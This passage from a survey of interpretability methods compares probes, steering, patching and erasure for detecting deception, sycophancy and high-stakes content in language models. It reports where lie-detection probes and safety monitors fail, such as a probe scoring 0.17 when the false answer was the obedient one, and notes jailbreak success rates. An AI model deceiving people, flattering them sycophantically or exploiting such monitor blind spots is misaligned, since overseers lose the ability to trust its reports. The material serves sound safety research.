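All the earlier probes in the table rated the wrong sum in the right brackets as more truthful, including the one trained on plain true and false statements with no instructions to lie. The researchers suggest that models learn to be honest during training, which links dishonesty with disobedience in their activations.

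The result for instructed pairs also qualifies the earlier success on Roleplaying, where a probe of this type reached 0.964. Both answers followed the same prompt there too, so the shared prompt alone cannot explain the fall to 0.44. A more likely reason is that in the instructed pairs the false answer is the one that fits the assigned character, so complying with the prompt means answering falsely.

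To train the new probe, von Klinski and colleagues added questions with a system prompt instructing the model to answer incorrectly. In these examples the false answer is more likely and also complies better with the prompt, so neither likelihood nor compliance predicts truth across the whole training set. Marks and Tegmark's negated statements work the same way. The perfect scores for likelihood and compliance are expected because the training data were designed to remove those shortcuts. The score of 0.98 with the same character prompt is better evidence because the training data included no such characters.

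Other shortcuts probably remain. On Gemma 4 31B, the "did you lie?" probe was nearly perfect on all three shortcut tests but had an AUC of only 0.17 when both answers followed the character's prompt.

The new probe also detects only statements that contradict the ordinary assistant's beliefs, which is narrower than detecting deception. It would flag the actor but miss a dealer who misleads a customer with carefully chosen true statements. Few existing tests would reveal that it misses this kind of deception. EleutherAI's *aletheia retrospective*, written after a lie-detection contest, notes that the contest's lies were often factual claims that could be checked without understanding the speaker's goals. It predicts that this kind of checking will become less useful as models take on work that depends on weighing evidence, where a lie may be a slanted judgement that contains no false facts.

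## Probes, steering and causal tests compared

The studies of the seven properties used different models and data, so differences between their results may have little to do with the methods. In *Probing and Steering for Safety-Relevant Behaviours in Large Language Models*, Bajwa and Poesio used the same model, Llama-3.1-8B, and the same procedure to look for three properties: deception, high stakes and *sycophancy*, which means deferring to a user's stated belief instead of answering accurately. For each property they computed directions by difference of means and by logistic regression, with up to three pooling rules. They tested every direction as a detector and steered with three of them.

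Earlier work suggested that the best direction for detecting a property is often not the best for steering. Nearly parallel sentiment directions had unequal effects, control probes for user attributes steered better than the more accurate reading probes, and inference-time intervention worked best with a difference-of-means direction. Bajwa and Poesio asked whether this pattern would hold within a single model.

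### Three properties in one model

The deception probes were trained on instructed pairs, and the high-stakes probes on a sample of the short messages from McKenzie and colleagues. In the sycophancy data, a user who claims to be a professor states a belief, such as 18 − 12 = 5, and asks what the assistant believes. A sycophantic reply agrees with a false belief, while a candid reply gives the true answer. In 29% of the candid training examples, the user is right, so the candid reply agrees with the user. The training statements cover topics such as cities, translations and companies, while the test statements cover arithmetic.

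The table gives AUCs on data unlike the training data:

| Probe | Deception, AI Liar | Deception, Roleplaying | High stakes, real chats | Sycophancy, arithmetic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Difference of means, last token | 0.959 | 0.669 | 0.687 | 0.879 |
| Difference of means, mean | 0.992 | 0.654 | 0.737 | 0.802 |
| Logistic regression, last token | 0.818 | 0.554 | 0.686 | 0.847 |
| Logistic regression, mean | 0.974 | 0.706 | 0.774 | 0.825 |
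| Logistic regression, attention | 0.989 | 0.657 | 0.755 | 0.861 |

Logistic regression with mean pooling did best on high stakes, clearly ahead of the difference of means. Bajwa and Poesio report the same for deception, but they combined two deception datasets, Roleplaying and AI Liar, and 93% of the examples come from Roleplaying. On AI Liar alone, the difference of means was slightly ahead.

For sycophancy, probing the last token worked best and mean pooling worked worst. The sycophantic and candid replies follow one template and differ mainly in the final word, so averaging across tokens weakens the signal. The attention probe could learn how much weight to give each token, and in one example it gave 38% of its weight to the answer. Sycophancy depends on the user's claim, the truth and the reply together, but a probe can detect it from one position if the model has already combined information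 about all three there.

These probes may have detected only agreement, however. Suppose a probe gave every reply that agrees with the user one score and every other reply a lower one. It would rank sycophantic replies above the 71% of candid replies that disagree and tie with the remaining 29%:

$$\text{AUC} = 0.71 + \tfrac{1}{2}\times 0.29 = 0.855$$

If the arithmetic set has the same proportions, only two of the five probes beat this figure, both by a small margin. All five scored at least 0.928 on new examples from the training subjects, so on those subjects they had learned more than agreement. Bajwa and Poesio acknowledge that they did not directly compare sycophantic and genuine agreement.

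### Changing a judgement without changing behaviour

The researchers measured steering in two ways. The first is the *normalised indirect effect*, which Marks and Tegmark used for truth. The model reads a transcript that lacks the property and answers a yes-or-no question about whether the property is present, while the researchers steer only the transcript's tokens. They record the probability of "yes" minus that of "no". The effect is how much steering changes this difference, divided by the gap in the same measure between unsteered transcripts with and without the property.

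For the second measure, the model writes its own reply under steering, and Claude Haiku 4.5 rates how strongly the reply shows the behaviour, from 1 to 10. The table gives both measures at a strength of +1, which is meant to move activations by one class gap:

| Test set | Effect on judgement: difference of means | Logistic regression | Attention | Behaviour: no steering | Difference of means | Logistic regression | Attention |
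|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deception, Roleplaying | 0.13 | −0.02 | 0.09 | 6.71 | 7.12 | 7.88 | 7.75 |
| High stakes, real chats | 0.72 | 0.12 | 0.25 | 1.67 | 1.92 | 2.04 | 1.71 |
| Sycophancy, arithmetic | −0.92 | 0.02 | 0.54 | 1.04 | 9.42 | 1.04 | 1.00 |

For deception and high stakes, the difference of means changed the model's judgement most. For high stakes, the effect reached 1.34 at double strength, but the behaviour score rose only to 2.38 and the coherence rating fell from 6.21 to 3.92. The model judged ordinary chats as high-stakes but didn't treat them much more seriously in its replies. On messages like those in training, however, the behaviour score rose from 4.08 to 7.54.

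The conflict was reversed for sycophancy. Steering with the difference of means at strength +1 made the replies strongly sycophantic but moved the model's judgement away from "sycophantic". At half that strength behaviour barely changed, and at double the replies were incoherent. Only the attention direction shifted judgement steadily.

The size of the normalised effect also needs careful interpretation. On the high-stakes training domain, steering with the difference of means moved the effect from −4.30 to 1.57, a shift of 5.87. The underlying difference in probabilities can only range from −1 to 1, so an effect of 1, which equals the natural gap between the classes, is a change of at most 2/5.87, or 0.34. The unsteered model hardly distinguished the two classes when asked, so an effect of 1 there is a small change in its answer.

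The strength setting may favour the difference of means as well. Adding the difference of means $\Delta$ moves the average activation without the behaviour exactly onto the average with it. Another direction, at angle $\theta$ to $\Delta$, can match the two averages only along itself, which takes a push of length

$$\lVert\Delta\rVert\cos\theta$$

A direction at 60 degrees would be pushed half as far at the same nominal strength. This cannot fully explain the result, because on AI Liar, steering with logistic regression moved the model's judgement the wrong way.

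Bajwa and Poesio chose layers separately for detection and steering. For deception, detection was best at layer 12 of 32, and steering changed judgement most at layers 11–15. For high stakes, the best detection layer was 20 and the best steering layers were 6–10. For sycophancy, they were 19 and 6–10. In the last two cases, the steering range ended nine or ten layers before the detection layer. The test may contribute to this gap because the model answers at the end of the prompt, so later layers have to carry the steered information there from the transcript. A change made too late would not reach the answer.

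These results come from one small model. Nobody checked the judge against human ratings, and each behaviour score averages only 24 replies. The researchers steered only inputs that lacked the behaviour, so they did not test whether a direction can suppress it. Their detection scores were also low. On the same real chats, the attention probe of McKenzie and colleagues reached about 0.96 with a 70-billion-parameter model, compared with 0.755 here. The researchers attribute their low scores to the model's size, but that is probably a minor cause, because in the earlier study moving from 70 to 8 billion parameters lowered the average AUC only from 0.916 to 0.887.

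### Controls for probes

A *control task* tests how much of a probe's score comes from the probe itself. Hewitt and Liang introduced the idea in 2019 by giving words random labels and measuring how well a probe learned them. A simpler version shuffles the training labels. *From Encoding to Generation* (2026) does this for a probe that identifies which of ten emotions a text describes. The probe's accuracy fell from 63.6% to 10.6% after shuffling. But a classifier that used only word counts reached 54.6%, so most of the probe's advantage over chance required no language model. Shuffling does not reveal such shortcuts, because it breaks the link between word counts and labels as well as the link between emotions and labels.

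Another control runs the probe on a network with random weights, as *Beyond Tokens in Language Models* (2025) does for text genre. The paper takes a higher score on the trained model as evidence against spurious correlations, but this does not follow, because training can also teach a model to encode a shortcut. The probes for race in X-rays suggest a stricter control, using a network trained on everyday photographs. Those probes did about as well on that network as on disease classifiers, but worse on a random network.

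A *text-only baseline* gets the same text as the language model but not the model's activations. *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation* (2026) builds four for unsafe prompts, from single words, word pairs, strings of three to five characters, and the length of the prompt alone. It compares its probes with the best of the four, which is sensible because a weak baseline makes any probe look good.

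The baseline also needs access to everything the model has read. In *Why2Speak* (2026), probes that predict whether a model will intervene beat a word-count classifier only modestly before the model reasons, but substantially afterwards. The classifier is given only the prompt, so the larger gap after reasoning may come from the written reasoning itself. Training a second classifier on that reasoning would test this. *Why2Speak* does choose the probe's layer within the training data, which avoids a common source of inflated scores, picking the best of many layers on the test set.

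*Narrative Lookahead in LLMs* (2026) uses a stronger baseline, a separate embedding model that reads the story up to the same character position as the probed model. According to the paper, beating this baseline would show only that the information is easier to extract from the activations, not that the text lacks it.

Testing on new data is the most demanding of these controls. At a false-alarm rate of 1%, Bajwa and Poesio's high-stakes attention probe detected 94% of high-stakes messages from its own dataset but only 7% of those in real chats. The AUC fell from 0.996 to 0.755, which understates the decline a monitor would show in use.

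Whether a probe is worth using also depends on the alternatives. In September 2026, Guan and colleagues compared probes with monitors that read the text, using the same answers from Qwen2.5-32B. The two text monitors had AUCs of 0.995 and 0.996, compared with 0.982 for the best probe. Their thresholds also transferred better. With thresholds set for 5% false alarms on separate data, the best probe flagged 19.0% of safe answers and the text monitors flagged about 6%. When the monitors ran while answers were being written, the best text monitor detected 94.8% of unsafe answers, typically after 3% of the answer. It detected slightly more than the rolling-mean probe, and much earlier, but raised more false alarms.

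The probe's main advantage was again that it needed little additional computation, while the best text monitor needed about 760,000 times as much. This makes probes attractive as monitors, but it doesn't show whether the model uses the property.

### Side effects of steering

Steering can show that changing a direction changes the output, but the change may come with damage to everything else. Wu, Arora and colleagues (2025), in *AxBench*, built a benchmark that takes this into account. It covers 500 concepts in two small models, Gemma-2-2B and Gemma-2-9B. A language model rates each steered answer from 0 to 2 for the presence of the concept $c$, for following the instruction $i$, and for fluency $f$. The overall score is the harmonic mean:

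$$S = \frac{3}{1/c + 1/i + 1/f}$$

An answer with full marks on two of the three ratings and 1 on the third scores 1.5 overall. If any rating is zero, the overall score is zero, as when an answer is full of the concept but unrelated to the question.

AxBench also tests features from *sparse autoencoders* (SAEs). An SAE is a network that learns, without labels, to rebuild activations as sums of a few directions from a large dictionary. Each direction is a *feature*, and researchers usually have a language model describe it from the texts that activate it. The table gives averages over both models:

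| Method | Detection, AUC | Steering, 0–2 |
|---|---|---|
| Difference of means | 0.942 | 0.239 |
| Linear probe | 0.940 | 0.098 |
| ReFT-r1 (one direction trained for both tasks) | 0.938 | 0.543 |
| Prompting | 0.929 | 0.894 |
| SAE feature chosen with labelled data | 0.917 | 0.157 |
| Word counts | 0.914 | – |
| SAE feature chosen by its description | 0.695 | 0.165 |
| LoRA, an inexpensive form of fine-tuning | – | 0.615 |

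The difference of means and the probe detect concepts equally well, but the difference of means steers more than twice as well. Choosing SAE features with labelled data greatly improves detection but slightly worsens steering. These results match the pattern Bajwa and Poesio found for deception and high stakes. Word counts again detect concepts almost as well as the probes, even though the test includes passages that use a concept's words in another sense.

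With every method, stronger steering made the models follow instructions less well. Asking for the concept in the prompt worked best overall. This matters more for controlling a model than for learning what a direction does.

SAE features did better in later work. In *Steering LLMs?*, Jørgensen and Hansen (2026) matched features to topics on the question-and-answer network Stack Exchange by comparing how often a feature was active over a whole post with the tags users had given the post. The features they selected steered Gemma-2-9B almost as well as LoRA had in AxBench, although prompting was still better. The comparison with LoRA is loose because the two studies used different concepts. Prompting also did better on the new concepts than it had in AxBench, which suggests that the new ones were easier. The selection kept only the 50 best matches at a time, so the result does not describe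 a typical feature.

Choosing features for steering remains difficult. *From Input to Output* (2026) selects them with an agent that examines both the texts that activate a feature and the effects of changing it. On AxBench concepts, this method scored 23.2% higher than no selection and 30.5% higher than an earlier filter on a combined measure of steering quality and coverage. By these figures, the earlier filter did about 6% worse than no selection.

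AxBench is also limited for diffuse properties because its concepts come from automatic descriptions of SAE features, which Wu and colleagues say often favour single tokens over high-level abstractions. Topics of whole posts are closer to diffuse properties, but neither benchmark shows how well SAE features would work for intent or honesty.

Guan and colleagues tested steering as a safeguard against *jailbreaks*, prompts written to get around a model's safety training. With one such prompt, the unmodified models gave harmful answers in 41% of cases. Steering with a difference of means or a probe direction left the rate at 41%, and a more elaborate method lowered it to 31%. Direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains the model on pairs of better and worse answers, lowered it to 3%, but the rate rose to 44% when the DPO-trained models were later trained on harmless data.

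A probe could restore much of the lost protection. On one retrained 14-billion-parameter model, blocking the answers a probe flagged cut successful attacks from 50.0% to 4.2%, while refusals of harmless requests rose from 10.8% to 12.4%. But the probe used the activations of a separate, larger model that processed each exchange again, so it was an external monitor, and its results are not evidence about what the 14-billion-parameter model represents.

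### The dispute over patched directions

Patching uses activations from real inputs and so avoids some of steering's problems. When a search such as DAS chooses the direction, however, a successful patch may create a route through the network that it does not normally use. Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, call this an interpretability illusion and explain it with a tiny network. For an input $x$, the network has three hidden units and copies the input to the output:

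$$h = (x,\,0,\,x), \qquad y = 0\cdot h_1 + 2h_2 + h_3 = x$$

Only the third unit carries the input to the output. The first varies with the input but is disconnected from the output, and the second could affect the output but is zero for every input. Patching from an input of 5 into an input of 1 along the direction halfway between the first two units changes the hidden values from (1, 0, 1) to (3, 2, 1), and the output becomes 2 × 2 + 1 = 5. The patch produces the correct output for an input of 5 without changing the third unit, because the difference in the first unit determines how much the patch changes the second, which then changes the output.

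Makelov and colleagues then looked for the same effect in GPT-2 small. In each prompt, two people such as Mary and John go to a shop, John hands someone a drink, and the model has to complete the sentence with the recipient's name. Its preference for "Mary" depends on information about the order of the names. They used DAS to find a direction for that order in both the residual stream and a feed-forward layer that earlier work had found unimportant. The table shows how far each patch reduced the preference for the right name. At 100% the preference is gone, and above that the model favours the wrong name on average.

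| What they patched | Feed-forward layer | Residual stream |
|---|---|---|
| All activations there | −8% | 124% |
| The direction from DAS | 47% | 141% |
| The direction without its disconnected part | 14% | 128% |

In the feed-forward layer, patching one direction had a large effect, although patching the whole layer had none. Most of that effect depended on the direction's disconnected part, which the layer's output weights ignore. The direction in the residual stream still worked without its disconnected part. Makelov and colleagues conclude that residual-stream directions are less prone to the illusion.

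Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024), several of whom helped develop DAS, reject the word "illusion" in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments* and regard such directions as facts about how networks represent information. They argue that the test, which removes the disconnected part and repeats the patch, would also reject the third unit in the tiny network. That unit's direction, (0, 0, 1), splits into a disconnected part (0, −0.4, 0.8) and a remainder (0, 0.4, 0.2). In their calculation, using only the remainder gives an output of 1.8 instead of 5.

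That figure depends on scaling, though. Their calculation uses the remainder at its shortened length. Directional patching requires scaling it to length one, which gives hidden values of (1, 1.6, 1.8) and an output of 5. The suspect direction then also passes the test, because a network with one output has only one direction that can affect it. The tiny network shows how a patch can mislead, but it is too simple to show whether the test works.

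Critics of Makelov and colleagues have a stronger objection to the experiment on GPT-2. The patch in the feed-forward layer changed the model's answer in only 4.2% of cases, and the critics treat this as a failure to find anything. Makelov and colleagues had argued in advance that several components often share a task, so a component that closes half the gap matters even if it rarely changes the answer alone. Neither argument explains why patching the whole layer had no effect. The layer may contain two signals that normally cancel, which patching one direction separates. Makelov and colleagues consider this implausible as a general explanation because it would require such pairs in very many layers.

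The disagreement has since narrowed. Geiger, who co-wrote the reply, also co-wrote the version that Makelov, Lange and colleagues published in 2024. *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism* (2026) takes the question further by giving real models extra pathways that have no effect on ordinary prompts. The experimenters then know which interventions mislead, so they can score methods for detecting those interventions.

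### Erasure and null results

Erasure tests whether a model can perform its task without a property. Amnesic probing removes all the information about the property that a linear probe can find, then measures whether the model performs worse. LEACE (least-squares concept erasure), a later method, changes the activations so that they have zero covariance with the property. *A Mechanistic Interpretability Study of an Astronomy Foundation Model* (2026) states that this guarantees no linear predictor of the property can have a lower squared error than one that always gives the same answer.

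The guarantee holds only where the erasure is applied. In the astronomy model, the experimenters erased a measure of how spread out an object is in the sky. One attention step later, a linear probe could read it almost as well as before, because the remaining activations still contained enough information for the model to rebuild it. As a control, they fitted the same eraser to shuffled labels. The probe still scored 0.902, so removing an arbitrary direction did not destroy the information.

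*Refit the Probe* (2026) argues that deleting one direction does not test necessity. It recommends training a probe, removing its direction, training a new probe on what remains, and repeating until no linear probe beats chance. The last step is to remove all the directions together while the model runs. In one network trained on a parity task, this took 23 directions. A new probe then scored 0.514, where chance is 0.5, and the network solved the task as well as before. For another task, the search reached its limit of 100 directions in a 128-dimensional layer. Removing 100 random directions from that layer also seriously harmed performance, so a drop after removing the probe directions would have been little evidence of necessity.

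If erasing a direction doesn't change the model's output, the model may still use the property. The information may remain in another direction, at another token, or in a form that a linear probe cannot read, or later layers may restore it. Redundancy makes all of these more likely for diffuse properties. A better test is to erase the property at every position and layer, then train new probes on later layers to see whether it has returned.

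A drop after erasure can also mislead, because the directions for two properties can overlap. If they have a cosine of $\rho$, removing one leaves a share of $1-\rho^2$ of the other's squared length, as *Hidden not Deleted* (2026) explains. For example, if the directions for dishonesty and disobedience had a cosine of 0.8 in some model, erasing disobedience would remove 64% of the squared length of the dishonesty direction. It would then be hard to tell which property was responsible for a change in the model's honesty.

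One safeguard is to also measure unrelated abilities. *Decomposing the Depth Profile of Fine-Tuning* (2026) erases sentiment, negation and other concepts from BERT and compares the results with those of random erasures of equal strength. The erasures' effects were specific to the erased concept in 8 of 11 checks. Removing one direction had a larger effect on pairs of sentences than on single sentences, which the paper suggests is because pairs are less redundant.

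### The seven cases by method

The table summarizes the main results for each property. A dash means that the evidence described so far does not cover that method, though someone may have tried it.

| Property | Heat maps and deletion | Probes | Steering or edited inputs | Patching or ablation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Race in chest X-rays | No consistent region; detection stayed above chance with highlighted areas covered | Worked about as well on a network trained on photographs | Generated X-rays linked the prediction to bones and collarbones | Removing linear race information and retraining barely affected diagnosis |
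| Age in scans and faces | Methods contradicted each other about the ventricles | – | Changing up to ten attributes reversed 93.9% of decisions about faces | – |
| Pictures made by AI | Eight of 17 maps beat a random one on fully generated pictures | A classifier on frozen features had learned file formats | Restoring an edited region's original content hardly changed one detector's verdicts | – |
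| Sentiment in text | Activation maps can highlight neutral punctuation | Several methods found similar directions | Changed the tone of generated text | Ablation removed 76% of above-chance accuracy |
| A user's age and background | – | Word counts were as accurate | Changed answers, sometimes about other attributes too | Ablation could suppress a cue's influence on recommendations |
| Harmful intent and high stakes | – | Accuracy depended on pooling and text length | For high stakes, changed judgement more than behaviour | – |
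| Honesty and deception | – | Failed when obeying the prompt favoured a false answer | Changed true-or-false labels, but hardly changed how deceptive replies were | Patching located information about truth at a statement's full stop |

The empty cells in the last column matter most for claims that a model uses a property. Even for race, where researchers did remove the information, they then trained a new disease classifier and did not establish what the original one relied on.

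### Checks for a claim of representation and use

Someone who claims that a model represents and uses a diffuse property could run these checks in order. The early ones take little effort and can make the later ones unnecessary.

1. Check the labels independently of the model that produced them. In one set of lies from Liars' Bench, a second model disputed 34% of the labels.
2. Treat both classes identically and try to predict the label from shortcuts alone. The first detector of AI-generated review photographs had learned file formats, and word counts matched the probes for users' ages.
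3. Run the probe on a network that has no reason to use the property. This is how Glocker and colleagues showed that a race probe says little about a disease classifier.
4. Test on new data in which the likely shortcuts point to the wrong answer, with the threshold already fixed. A lie detector trained on instructed pairs had an AUC of 0.17 when the false answer was the obedient one.
5. If the claim includes a location, compare the heat map with maps made without the model, and repeat the deletion test with another kind of replacement. Grad-CAM did worse than a random map on fully generated photographs.
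6. Patch the property between matched real inputs in the original model, and compare the result with random directions and with patching the whole component. In GPT-2, one direction in a feed-forward layer had an effect that the whole layer lacked.
7. Erase the property at all positions, train new probes to confirm that it is gone, and compare the damage with that from random directions. Ablating only the commas in film reviews would have missed more than half of the sentiment direction's effect on accuracy.
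8. Measure what the model does as well as how it answers questions about the property, and check that its output stays coherent. Llama-3.1-8B came to judge ordinary chats as high-stakes while its own replies hardly changed.
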